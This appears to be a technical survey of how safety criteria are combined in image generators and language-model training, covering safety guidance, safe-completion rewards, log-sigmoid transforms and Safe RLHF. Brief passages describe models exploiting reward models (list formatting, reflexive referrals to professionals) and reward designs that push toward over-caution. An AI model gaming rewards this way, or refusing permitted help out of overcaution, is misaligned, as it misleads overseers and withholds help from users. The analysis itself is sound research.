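The network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once without any text. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt changes the image. The model exaggerates this difference by a factor g, often 7.5, and uses

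ε(z) + g[ε(z, prompt) − ε(z)]

as its noise estimate, where ε is the network's prediction. This is called classifier-free guidance.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction, conditioned on a text that lists harms. Their list has 20 keywords, including "hate", "violence", "suicide", "nudity" and "theft". The model subtracts the harm direction from the prompt direction:

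ε(z) + g[ε(z, prompt) − ε(z) − μ(ε(z, harms) − ε(z))]

The factor μ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the harm prediction by more than a threshold, and at most 1 elsewhere, so the correction acts mainly where the prompt moves the image toward the listed harms. In all but the strongest of the method's four settings, the correction starts only after 7 to 15 steps, which preserves the image's overall composition.

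The researchers tested this on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate images. They checked the images with Q16, which covers many kinds of harm, and NudeNet, which detects nudity, and counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The strongest setting cut the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%, which is roughly the classifiers' false-positive rate. The share fell in all seven categories of harm, including sexual content (35% to 6%) and violence (43% to 14%).

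Subtracting the harm direction resembles following a classifier's gradient. If the noise predictions were exact, the difference between the predictions with and without a text would be proportional to the gradient of the log-probability that the text describes the image, with the sign reversed. But Safe Latent Diffusion steers without a safety classifier, and it changes the image during generation without changing the generator's parameters. The network also receives all 20 keywords as one text and returns a single direction, which may differ from the average of the directions for the separate keywords.

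### One direction for several harms

In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list of harms gives better protection. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the keyword list on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark designed for video generators. They used NudeNet to judge the images from sexual prompts and Q16 to judge those from violent prompts.

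| Harms in the list | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safety guidance) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Guiding the model away from sexual content alone almost eliminated harmful images on sexual prompts. When the keyword list covered all seven categories, nearly half the images from those prompts were harmful, even though the list still included the sexual keywords. On violent prompts, the full list produced harmful images about twice as often as the violence keywords alone.

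The categories conflict more on sexual prompts than on violent ones. Guidance away from any mismatched category helped on violent prompts, and guidance away from hate and sexual content together worked better than either did alone. Mismatched categories did little on sexual prompts, and guidance away from hate raised the harmful rate by 5.2 percentage points. With 500 prompts, rates around 70% have a standard error of about 2 points, so that rise is weak evidence by itself. The team repeated the test with other keyword lists, with a newer model, and with SAFREE, a safeguard that edits the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the latent.

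| Setup, sexual prompts | No guidance | Hate | Sexual content | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 keywords | 67.2% | 72.4% | 3.2% | 48.8% |
| Only the seven category names | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| 42 detailed keywords | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The full list did worse than the matching category in every row, so the finding that a combined direction protects less against sexual content than the matching one is robust. Guidance away from one harm may sometimes increase another, but that result depends on the setup, since the harmful effect of the hate direction disappeared with the detailed keywords and on Stable Diffusion 3.

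### Cancellation in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to illustrate the cancellation, though real latents have thousands. Suppose the unit vector pointing away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the one pointing away from hate is (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an applied direction with (1, 0) measures how fast sexual content falls.

| Direction applied | Vector | Reduction in sexual content |
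|---|---|---|
| Away from sexual content | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Away from hate | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 |
| Average of the two | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 |
| Average after adding violence at (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.07, 0) | −0.07 |

The average of two directions removes sexual content a fifth as fast as the matching direction, partly because its length is only 0.45 and partly because it points away from the matching direction. Rescaling the average to length 1 would raise the reduction from 0.20 to 0.45 but would not correct the angle. With a third direction included, the average pushes slightly toward sexual content, and rescaling it would strengthen that push.

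Averaging weakens a correction even when the directions don't oppose each other. If seven directions of length 1, one for each harm, were all perpendicular, their average would correct each harm only a seventh as much. A developer could offset this dilution by applying the average seven times as strongly, as long as such a large change didn't ruin the image. The weak protection from the full keyword list could come from opposition, dilution or both.

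The measured pair, hate and sexual content, did much better than the invented one. Joining them in one list raised the harmful rate only from 3.2% to 5.8%, even though hate alone had produced a higher rate than no guidance. One reason may be that the network processes the joined list as a single text. Xiang and colleagues don't report a run that adds seven separately computed directions, which would show how much of the loss comes from the geometry and how much from the wording.

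### The retention ratio and the changing conflict

To measure the loss, the team computed a "retention ratio" for each category at each denoising step. They projected the combined direction onto the category's own direction and divided the length of the projection by the length of the combined direction, with a minus sign if the two pointed opposite ways. Algebraically, this is the cosine of the angle between them:

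retention of category k = (combined · gₖ) / (‖combined‖ ‖gₖ‖)

A ratio of 1 means the combined direction is the same as the category's direction, 0 means the two are perpendicular, and a negative ratio means the combined direction works against the category. In the two-vector example, the ratio is 0.45 for both harms. On sexual prompts, the researchers found a notably low ratio for the sexual direction, which fits the poor result with all seven categories.

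Despite its name, the ratio is a cosine rather than a share, so the values need not add up to 1. Seven perpendicular directions of equal length, for example, would each have a ratio of 0.38, for a total of 2.65. The ratio also measures the change in angle but not any loss of length. A low positive ratio can therefore result from simple dilution, and only a negative one shows opposition.

The ratios rose and fell during denoising. Each category's direction depends on the network's predictions for the current latent, and the latent changes after every step. Early steps mostly determine the layout of a picture, and later ones add details such as blood or bare skin, so two corrections may align early on and conflict later. Fixed category weights can't adjust to these changes.

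The team also used principal component analysis to plot the directions in three dimensions, where some appeared to point opposite ways. The plot is weaker evidence than the harmful rates because the standard analysis subtracts the average direction first, which can make vectors that all point roughly the same way look opposed.

### Picking one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), uses one category at a time. At each denoising step, it computes a harm direction for each of the seven categories and compares it with the prompt direction, ε(z, prompt) − ε(z). It selects the category with the highest cosine similarity, which is the one the prompt is pulling the image toward most directly, and applies Safe Latent Diffusion with only that category's keywords. The version for SAFREE picks the category that accounts for the largest part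 of the prompt's representation.

The team tested CASG on four sets of prompts, with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. An image counted as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Test set | No guidance | Safe Latent Diffusion | With CASG | SAFREE | With CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
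| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% | 24.2% | 17.5% |
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

CASG lowered the harmful rate in all eight comparisons, but the largest gain, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, depends on the wording of the keyword list. Replacing the keywords with synonyms lowered the harmful rate of ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two thirds of the reduction CASG achieved with the original keywords. With the synonyms, CASG reached 10.6%. Across four keyword lists, CASG's advantage ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 points.

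The researchers also had GPT-4o choose one category from the prompt before generation began. This gave 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, so most of the gain came from using a single category, and switching categories between steps improved the result by another 2.5 points. On Unsafe Diffusion, the fixed choice did worse than the full list, at 20.1% against 15.7%, while CASG reached 9.8%. The researchers attribute the worse result to misclassified prompts and to the choice being fixed once generation starts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

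On harmless captions, image quality was almost the same with CASG as with the unmodified safeguard. For Safe Latent Diffusion, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, went from 29.2 to 29.4, compared with 31.4 without guidance. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set, stayed at about 52. For SAFREE, FID worsened slightly, from 43.8 to 46.3. On harmful prompts, CASG can change the subject of the picture, which the researchers consider acceptable. CASG is also slower because each category needs its own noise prediction. With seven categories, an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0.

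### A prompt that carries two harms

CASG assumes that one category dominates at any moment. If a prompt asks for a violent and sexual scene, and the cosine is 0.40 for violence and 0.38 for sexual content at every step, CASG corrects only for violence. The earlier table suggests this could be serious, since guidance away from violence alone left 59.4% of images from sexual prompts harmful, and guidance away from sexual content left 26.4% of images from violent prompts harmful.

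In practice, the category CASG selects may alternate between steps. As the correction removes violence, the image should align less with that category, and CASG could then select sexual content. It would then behave like the worst-score rule applied at each step. But the number of steps is limited, and a harm corrected late may already be part of the image's layout.

In the two-vector example, if an image is both sexual and hateful, applying (1, 0) reduces sexual content by 1.00 but increases hate by 0.60. The average, stretched to length 1, reduces both by 0.45. Averaging is the better rule here because both directions are relevant. It fails on a prompt with one harm because the other categories contribute corrections that the image doesn't need. A compromise would be to average only the categories whose cosine exceeds some threshold, or to look for a step that improves all of them, as the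 gradient-conflict methods for language models do.

Xiang and colleagues didn't test either option or report separate results for prompts with two harms. I2P allows a prompt to belong to several categories, so the overall rate probably includes some of these prompts, but an average over thousands of prompts could easily hide a failure on them.

### Training an image model on several harms

Developers who train the generator, or a component added to it, can merge scores as they do for text. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small network that sets, every few denoising steps, how strongly to push an image away from unsafe content. Their safety score is a weighted average of scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, and the reward for the finished image also includes its attractiveness and its match to the prompt. On prompts from I2P,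 the network reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's rate of harmful images from 41% to 21%, the same rate as SAFREE's.

A low score from one detector can offset a high score from the other. With equal weights, a violent image without nudity that gets 0.9 from the moderation service and 0 from NudeNet averages 0.45, and it passes because Han and Lee count an image as unsafe only above 0.5. It would fail under the rule Schramowski and colleagues used, which counts an image as unsafe if either classifier flags it. Han and Lee's main results give one rate for all seven kinds of harm, using the same averaged score, so they don't show whether such offsetting occurred. Their network sets only the strength of the correction, not its direction, so it can't switch between harms as CASG does.

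A low score on one harm can also be a poor predictor of scores on others. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO, mainly on prompts about nudity. It rewarded images for matching the prompt, but first shifted the embeddings of unsafe prompts toward safety. One version defined safety using descriptions of both safe and unsafe content, and the other used only unsafe descriptions.

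| Model | Nude body parts detected on I2P | Inappropriate images, all harms | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 646 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Safe and unsafe descriptions | 31 | 18.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 33.4% | 32.0% | 36.8% |

The version that produced the fewest nude body parts had almost twice the other's overall rate of inappropriate images. The paper's abstract gives 15 detections and 18.07% as results of one method, but no single model in the table achieved both. The version with both kinds of description improved on all seven harms. The version with the fewest nude body parts improved on five, but its harassment rate rose from 37.5% to 39.6% and its illegal activity rate stayed at about 40%. It did worse than the other version on every harm except nudity, so a developer who compared the two on nudity alone would choose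 the worse one for all the other harms.

### Merging separately trained safety modules

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate module for each of seven harms and then merged them. Each module is a small set of additional weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training data pairs an unsafe image with a similar safe one, and the module learns to make the safe image more likely for both the unsafe prompt and its harmless counterpart. The rates of harmful images below come from 8,000 held-out pairs of prompts, with Q16 and NudeNet used to classify the images.

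| Model | Hate | Violence | Sexual content | Average of all seven harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 49% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Hate module | 11% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| Violence module | 18% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Sexual-content module | 18% | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| One module trained on all seven | 17% | 22% | 16% | 20% |
| Seven modules, merged | 6% | 9% | 7% | 7% |

(The paper prints an average of 16% for the module trained on all seven harms, but the seven rates behind it average 20%.)

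Each of these modules reduced every harm, whereas the directions in Xiang and colleagues' experiment worked against each other's criteria. The hate module even reduced sexual content more than the module trained to reduce it. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. The training method may also matter. Guidance only pushes an image away from a description, but these modules learned to produce a specific safe picture, and safe pictures for different harms may have much in common.

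The merging rule, Co-Merge, selects neurons from the modules instead of averaging them. The researchers ran 100 unsafe prompts through each module and recorded which module responded most strongly at each neuron. The merged module takes each neuron from the module that most often had the strongest response there. This selection resembles CASG's choice of a category, except that Co-Merge chooses once for each neuron and keeps that choice for every image.

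Averaging the weights of the seven modules left 14% of images harmful, no better than the hate module alone and twice the 7% of Co-Merge. Dilution is a plausible cause, since each module contributes only a seventh of its change to the average. Task vectors, a method that adds up the weight changes, left 25% of images harmful. It also ruined the generator's ability to match images to ordinary prompts, lowering its CLIP score from 33.5 to 4.8. Co-Merge was safer than plain averaging but matched prompts slightly less well, scoring 32.3 against 33.4.

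The advantage over joint training is less certain, because the merged version had seven times as much training if the joint module got the same 2,000 steps as each separate one. The gains do extend to prompts from other sources. The team measured harmful rates of 11% on I2P and 16% on Unsafe Diffusion, and Xiang and colleagues, who tested the released model independently, found 13.7% and 16.7%. In their tests, the merged model was about as safe as Safe Latent Diffusion with the full keyword list, and CASG had a lower harmful rate on all four prompt sets.

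Co-Merge depends on different harms mostly involving different neurons. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a study of removing concepts from image models, tests a similar idea on a small scale. Nudity and the style of Van Gogh depended on different blocks of the network, and combining the two edits left both about as effective as before, at 98.4% and 92.8% respectively. Churches and parachutes depended on the same block. After the researchers removed both in turn, the success rate of the church edit fell from 80% to 64%, while that of the parachute edit barely changed. Of these four concepts, only nudity is a harm. Violence and self-harm, which both involve blood and injury, may well overlap more than nudity and Van Gogh do.

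## Safe-completions: multiplying helpfulness by safety

A chatbot that receives a dangerous request can refuse, answer in full, or give only the harmless part of an answer. OpenAI's earlier safety training made little use of the third option, because it taught models to classify the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. Graders score the answer itself, and the reward is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety.

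### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues use a question about fireworks to illustrate the problem. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse unsafe requests, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It supplied calculations and a parts list. When they worded the same request slightly more suspiciously, o3 refused outright. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request sounded innocent. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

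The training has two stages. The model first learns from example answers that a reasoning model wrote after consulting the safety policy. These examples answer harmless requests directly, give general guidance without operational detail on restricted topics, and refuse the remaining requests with a short reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a mild or borderline one gets something in between. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked, but also if it helps indirectly, for example with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives.

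OpenAI rewrote part of its policy to suit the new method. Under the old rules on illicit behavior, the model refused any request that came too close to asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rules depend on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. They permit a broad overview of how car thieves work, for instance, but no detailed guidance. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

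### The product and the sum on four responses

Suppose a user asks for something the model can safely answer only in part, and the graders score four possible responses. The last two columns are weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with three quarters of the weight on helpfulness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Equal weights | 3/4 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
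| Full unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Partial safe answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The partial safe answer gets the highest reward under both the product and an equally weighted sum. The full unsafe answer gets the highest reward once helpfulness has more than about 71% of the weight in the sum.

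The product and the equal-weight sum rank all four responses in the same order, and a line of algebra explains why:

h × s = h + s − 1 + (1 − h)(1 − s)

Each response in the table has a perfect score on one criterion, so the last term is zero and the product is h + s minus 1. Subtracting the same constant from every reward does not affect training, so on these four responses, adding the two scores would train the generator the same way as multiplying them.

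The sum and the product diverge when a response falls short on both helpfulness and safety. A vague unsafe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 0 has a sum of 0.5, and adding the dangerous details raises the sum to 1. The product is 0 either way, so the generator gains nothing by making an unsafe answer more useful. In general, the product multiplies any gain in helpfulness by the safety score s, which makes it a gradual version of a gate.

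Multiplying also keeps the ranking the same when a score is rescaled. If the helpfulness grader used a scale of 0 to 10, adding the scores would rank the full unsafe answer, at 10, above the partial safe one, at 7. The products would all be ten times as large, so their order wouldn't change. A developer who multiplies scores therefore doesn't have to match their ranges to get the right ranking, although the size of the rewards would still matter relative to the KL penalty.

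### How OpenAI tested the method

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Both models had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, but one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

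Each model wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. About 67% concerned illicit behavior, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. Based on the prompt alone, a reasoning model classified the user's intent as benign, dual-use (possibly legitimate but open to misuse) or malicious. Automatic graders marked each response safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

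The table gives the change from the refusal-trained model to the safe-completion model in each pair.

| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 | Helpfulness, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | small gain | gain | gain |
| Dual-use | gain | small gain | +9 points | gain |
| Malicious | similar | more than +1.0 | +10 points | large gain |

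The gain of more than a full point on malicious prompts comes partly from the scale. A bare refusal gets 1, a response that only educates the user about safety gets 2, and one with useful alternatives gets 3. A model could gain a point by adding safety advice to every refusal, which is the kind of indirect help the reward encourages. The averages also leave out unsafe responses, so the two averages in each pair may cover different prompts.

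OpenAI recruited outside reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without showing them its policy or which model wrote each response. In the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses and 87% of the refusal-trained model's as safe. In the other pair, they found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%, and rated 90% of GPT-5's responses and 85% of o3's as safe. When the reviewers weighed helpfulness and safety together, they also preferred the safe-completion model in both pairs.

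### The severity of the remaining failures

Another grader, which was not given the policy, rated how harmful each unsafe response was. In both pairs, a smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity. The clearest evidence comes from 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless. On these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses in total, so its overall rate of moderate or high severity responses must have been at least about two thirds lower than o3's.

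In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart on these biological prompts and about half a point more helpful. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. Human reviewers saw a similar shift toward milder failures, giving the lowest safety rating a third less often to the controlled safe-completion model than to its counterpart, and half as often to GPT-5 as to o3.

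OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports less favorable results for the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning. This version did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual violations to be low severity. A reward that penalizes mild violations only mildly could produce this pattern, but so could other changes between the two models.

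There is fairly good evidence that safe-completion training improved on refusal training, especially from the blind human comparisons. But OpenAI evaluated its own method, and it wrote the policy, selected the prompts and built the automatic graders for that evaluation. If those graders used the rewritten policy, they probably graded o3 on rules it had not been trained to follow.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the multiplication. The two controlled models differed in their example answers as well as their reward, and the new reward included credit for indirect help. A third model trained on the same examples and the same two scores, but with the scores added instead of multiplied, would have shown what the multiplication contributed. The small comparison by Liang and colleagues found almost no difference between a sum and a product, which suggests that the multiplication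 may have contributed little.

### Whether newer models use the product

OpenAI still uses the name "safe completions", but mainly for a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) put its evaluations with challenging prompts under the heading "Disallowed Content", while the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts them under "Safe Completions". The main measure there is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the policy doesn't disallow the model's response or actions, so a bare refusal would pass. OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra improved on both measures over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

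That section gives test results but no reward formula, so the name doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra on the product of helpfulness and safety. Even for GPT-5, the system card describes the aim as maximizing helpfulness "subject to the safety policy's constraints". That rule differs because a constraint would exclude every violation, whereas the product accepts a mild violation if it makes the answer sufficiently more helpful.

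### The log-sigmoid transform and the logical "and"

In 2024, Wang and colleagues had derived a related rule from probability theory. They wanted the trained generator to produce the outputs the original might have produced, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, such a generator gives output y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × p(good | y)

where π₀(y) is the original probability and p(good | y) is the chance that people would judge y to be good. The ideal solution under a KL penalty with β = 1 is π₀(y) × exp(reward). The two expressions match if the reward is ln p(good | y), so the reward should be the logarithm of a probability.

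Reward models trained on human comparisons don't supply that probability. They give each output a score r, and only the difference between two scores has a meaning. The chance that people prefer one output to another is σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues therefore defined a good output as one that beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt, whose score is r_ref. This gives the log-sigmoid reward

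u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

With several criteria, they add one such term for each. If the judgements are independent, the total is the sum of logs described earlier, which acts as a logical "and" across the criteria.

The transform also gives diminishing returns. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, a person would hardly notice the difference, but training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better one by 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. But improving a response from 0.01 to 0.10 multiplies its odds by 11 with the raw scores and by 10 with the transformed ones. The slope of ln σ is the probability of losing to the reference, so training concentrates on responses that are still bad.

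The transform also reduces the incentive to exploit a reward model's mistakes at very high scores. Training on the raw helpfulness reward alone led the model to format more of its answers as lists, and training on the raw harmlessness reward alone led it to recommend a doctor, therapist or other professional more often. The transform reduced both tendencies.

The reference must suit the prompt. In tests on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid did not change the results. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw reward. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the original model's responses to the prompt would fall below.

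They combined the two criteria without weights, but the references had a similar effect, letting the developer favor one criterion over the other. A criterion with a low reference is easy to satisfy, so training soon shifts to the other one. The best weighted sum in their reinforcement-learning runs had put 0.6 on helpfulness, so they set a higher reference for helpfulness, at the 75th percentile.

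The transformed sum beat the weighted sum even when the trained model had moved only a short distance from the original. Wang and colleagues attribute this early lead to the "and" effect, because the model had had little opportunity to exploit the reward models. With a weaker KL penalty, the model moved further, the weighted sum's results declined, and the gap became much larger. The experiment used reward models with 220 million parameters and one small language model, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current systems.

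OpenAI's reward multiplies the scores without taking the logarithm, which weakens the requirement that an answer be both helpful and safe. Suppose the original generator gives a severe violation nine times as often as a perfect answer, and the violation's reward is 0 while the perfect answer's is 1. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds in favor of the perfect answer by e², or 7.4, so the violation remains slightly more common. With the logarithm and a safety score of 0.001 for the violation, the factor would be a million. Answers with zero reward can therefore still occur without the logarithm, and how rare they become depends on β. But the logarithm also magnifies a grader's mistakes near zero, so a harmless answer wrongly scored at 0.001 would almost disappear too.

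### False alarms that accumulate

OpenAI's formula has one safety score, apparently based on the policy for the prompt's category. A developer with seven safety classifiers might extend it by multiplying all seven scores. If each classifier gives an output a 95% chance of being safe, the product is 0.95⁷, or 0.70. With 13 classifiers, it would be 0.51.

The figure of 0.70 is correct if the scores are calibrated and the judgements are independent, but it is too low if the classifiers are merely cautious or if several of them react to the same doubtful feature.

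A discount that applied equally to every output wouldn't affect the ranking, but classifiers tend to give bland responses higher safety scores. Suppose a frank answer to a medical question has a helpfulness of 0.9 and scores 0.95 on each of seven classifiers, while a more guarded answer has a helpfulness of 0.7 and scores 0.99 on each. Multiplying helpfulness by all seven scores gives the frank answer a reward of 0.63 and the guarded one 0.65, so small deductions from many classifiers can push a model toward over-caution. Multiplying helpfulness by the average safety score instead would reverse the order, with 0.86 for the frank answer and 0.69 for the guarded one.

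This problem is worse with yes-or-no classifiers. If each of the seven wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent, about 30% of harmless outputs get a reward of zero.

Taking the seventh root of the product would stop the discount from growing with the number of classifiers. Seven scores of 0.95 would then give 0.95. But an output with 0.10 on one criterion and 1 on the other six would get 0.72, so a likely violation would reduce the reward by only 28%. Calibrating the classifiers on labelled data, or counting any score above a chosen level as 1, would reduce false alarms without weakening the penalty for a serious violation.

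### Zeros that hide differences

Every output with a safety score of zero gets zero reward, however harmful it is. If all the outputs sampled for a prompt are severe violations, they all get zero, so training doesn't favor the least harmful one. The intermediate safety scores help only with mild and borderline cases.

A safe response can also score close to zero. In the table of four responses, the bare refusal earns 0.10 and the full unsafe answer earns 0, while the partial safe answer scores far higher than both. If the helpfulness grader gave the bare refusal a zero, the model would have no incentive to choose it over the unsafe answer. This matters most early in training, when a model may not yet produce good partial answers. Giving credit for indirect help addresses the problem as long as the model explains its refusals. A more direct fix is to guarantee every safe response a minimum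 reward, for example with s × (0.2 + 0.8h), which would give the bare refusal 0.28 and the unsafe answer still 0.

### An exchange rate that nobody chose

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, the same percentage change in either score has the same effect, so a response that is half as safe but twice as helpful earns the same reward. A safety policy is unlikely to contain such a rule, and the consequences are worst for dangerous requests.

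A complete answer with a helpfulness of 1 earns more than the best fully safe response whenever its safety score is higher than the safe response's helpfulness. For an ordinary question where the safe response has a helpfulness of 0.8, the complete answer needs a safety score above 0.8. For a dangerous request where the model can only refuse and offer alternatives, with a helpfulness of 0.3, a safety score of 0.31 is enough. The safety score needed is therefore lowest for requests where the model can safely offer the least help. A clear violation should still earn less than the safe response, because its safety score should be close to zero. The risk comes from mild violations and from severe ones that the grader only partly detects.

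Raising the safety score to a power increases the penalty for less safe answers. With a reward of h × s³, the complete answer to the dangerous request would need a safety score of at least 0.67. However, the exponent acts as a weight that the developer has to choose. If the policy allows no violation for the sake of helpfulness, the developer could instead set the reward to zero below a minimum safety score. This would match OpenAI's description of its aim more closely, but more violations would then receive zero reward, including mild ones that the present formula ranks above severe ones.

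## Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm in place of a fixed weight

OpenAI described its aim for GPT-5 as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of a safety policy, although the published reward multiplies two scores. Two years earlier, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had included such a limit in the training problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The generator had to be as helpful as possible while its average harm stayed below a level that the developer chooses. The algorithm searches for the weight on harm that meets this limit.

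### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset with the same labelling scheme, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label, so a single preference would have mixed two largely unrelated judgements.

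Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that the cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round of training. Its accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, after they began adding prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

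### From a limit to an adjustable weight

Ideally, every response would have a cost of 0 or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0

J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a constant that the developer can raise to make the limit stricter. (With an average, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.)

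The Lagrangian combines the two quantities using a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

L = J_R − λJ_C

Training the generator raises L, and updating the multiplier lowers it. If the generator breaks the limit, J_C is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the generator meets the limit, the lowest possible L is J_R, which λ = 0 achieves. The generator whose lowest possible L is highest is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

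The derivative of L with respect to λ is −J_C, so a step of size α that lowers L is

λ ← max(0, λ + αJ_C)

Between two updates, λ is a constant and the generator trains on the reward R − λC, an ordinary weighted sum.

### Seven fixed weights for comparison

To test whether the adjustment mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained generators on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each generator's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less over-optimized helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 produced gains closer to those of Safe RLHF, but still smaller.

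In theory, a fixed weight can do as well. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that the constrained problem reduces to an unconstrained one once the multiplier has its optimal value, and proposes calculating that value first, then training once. The best fixed weight may have been between two of the seven, for instance between 2 and 5. A run with ν fixed at the value where the multiplier settled would show whether changing the weight during training helped or only saved a search for the right fixed weight.

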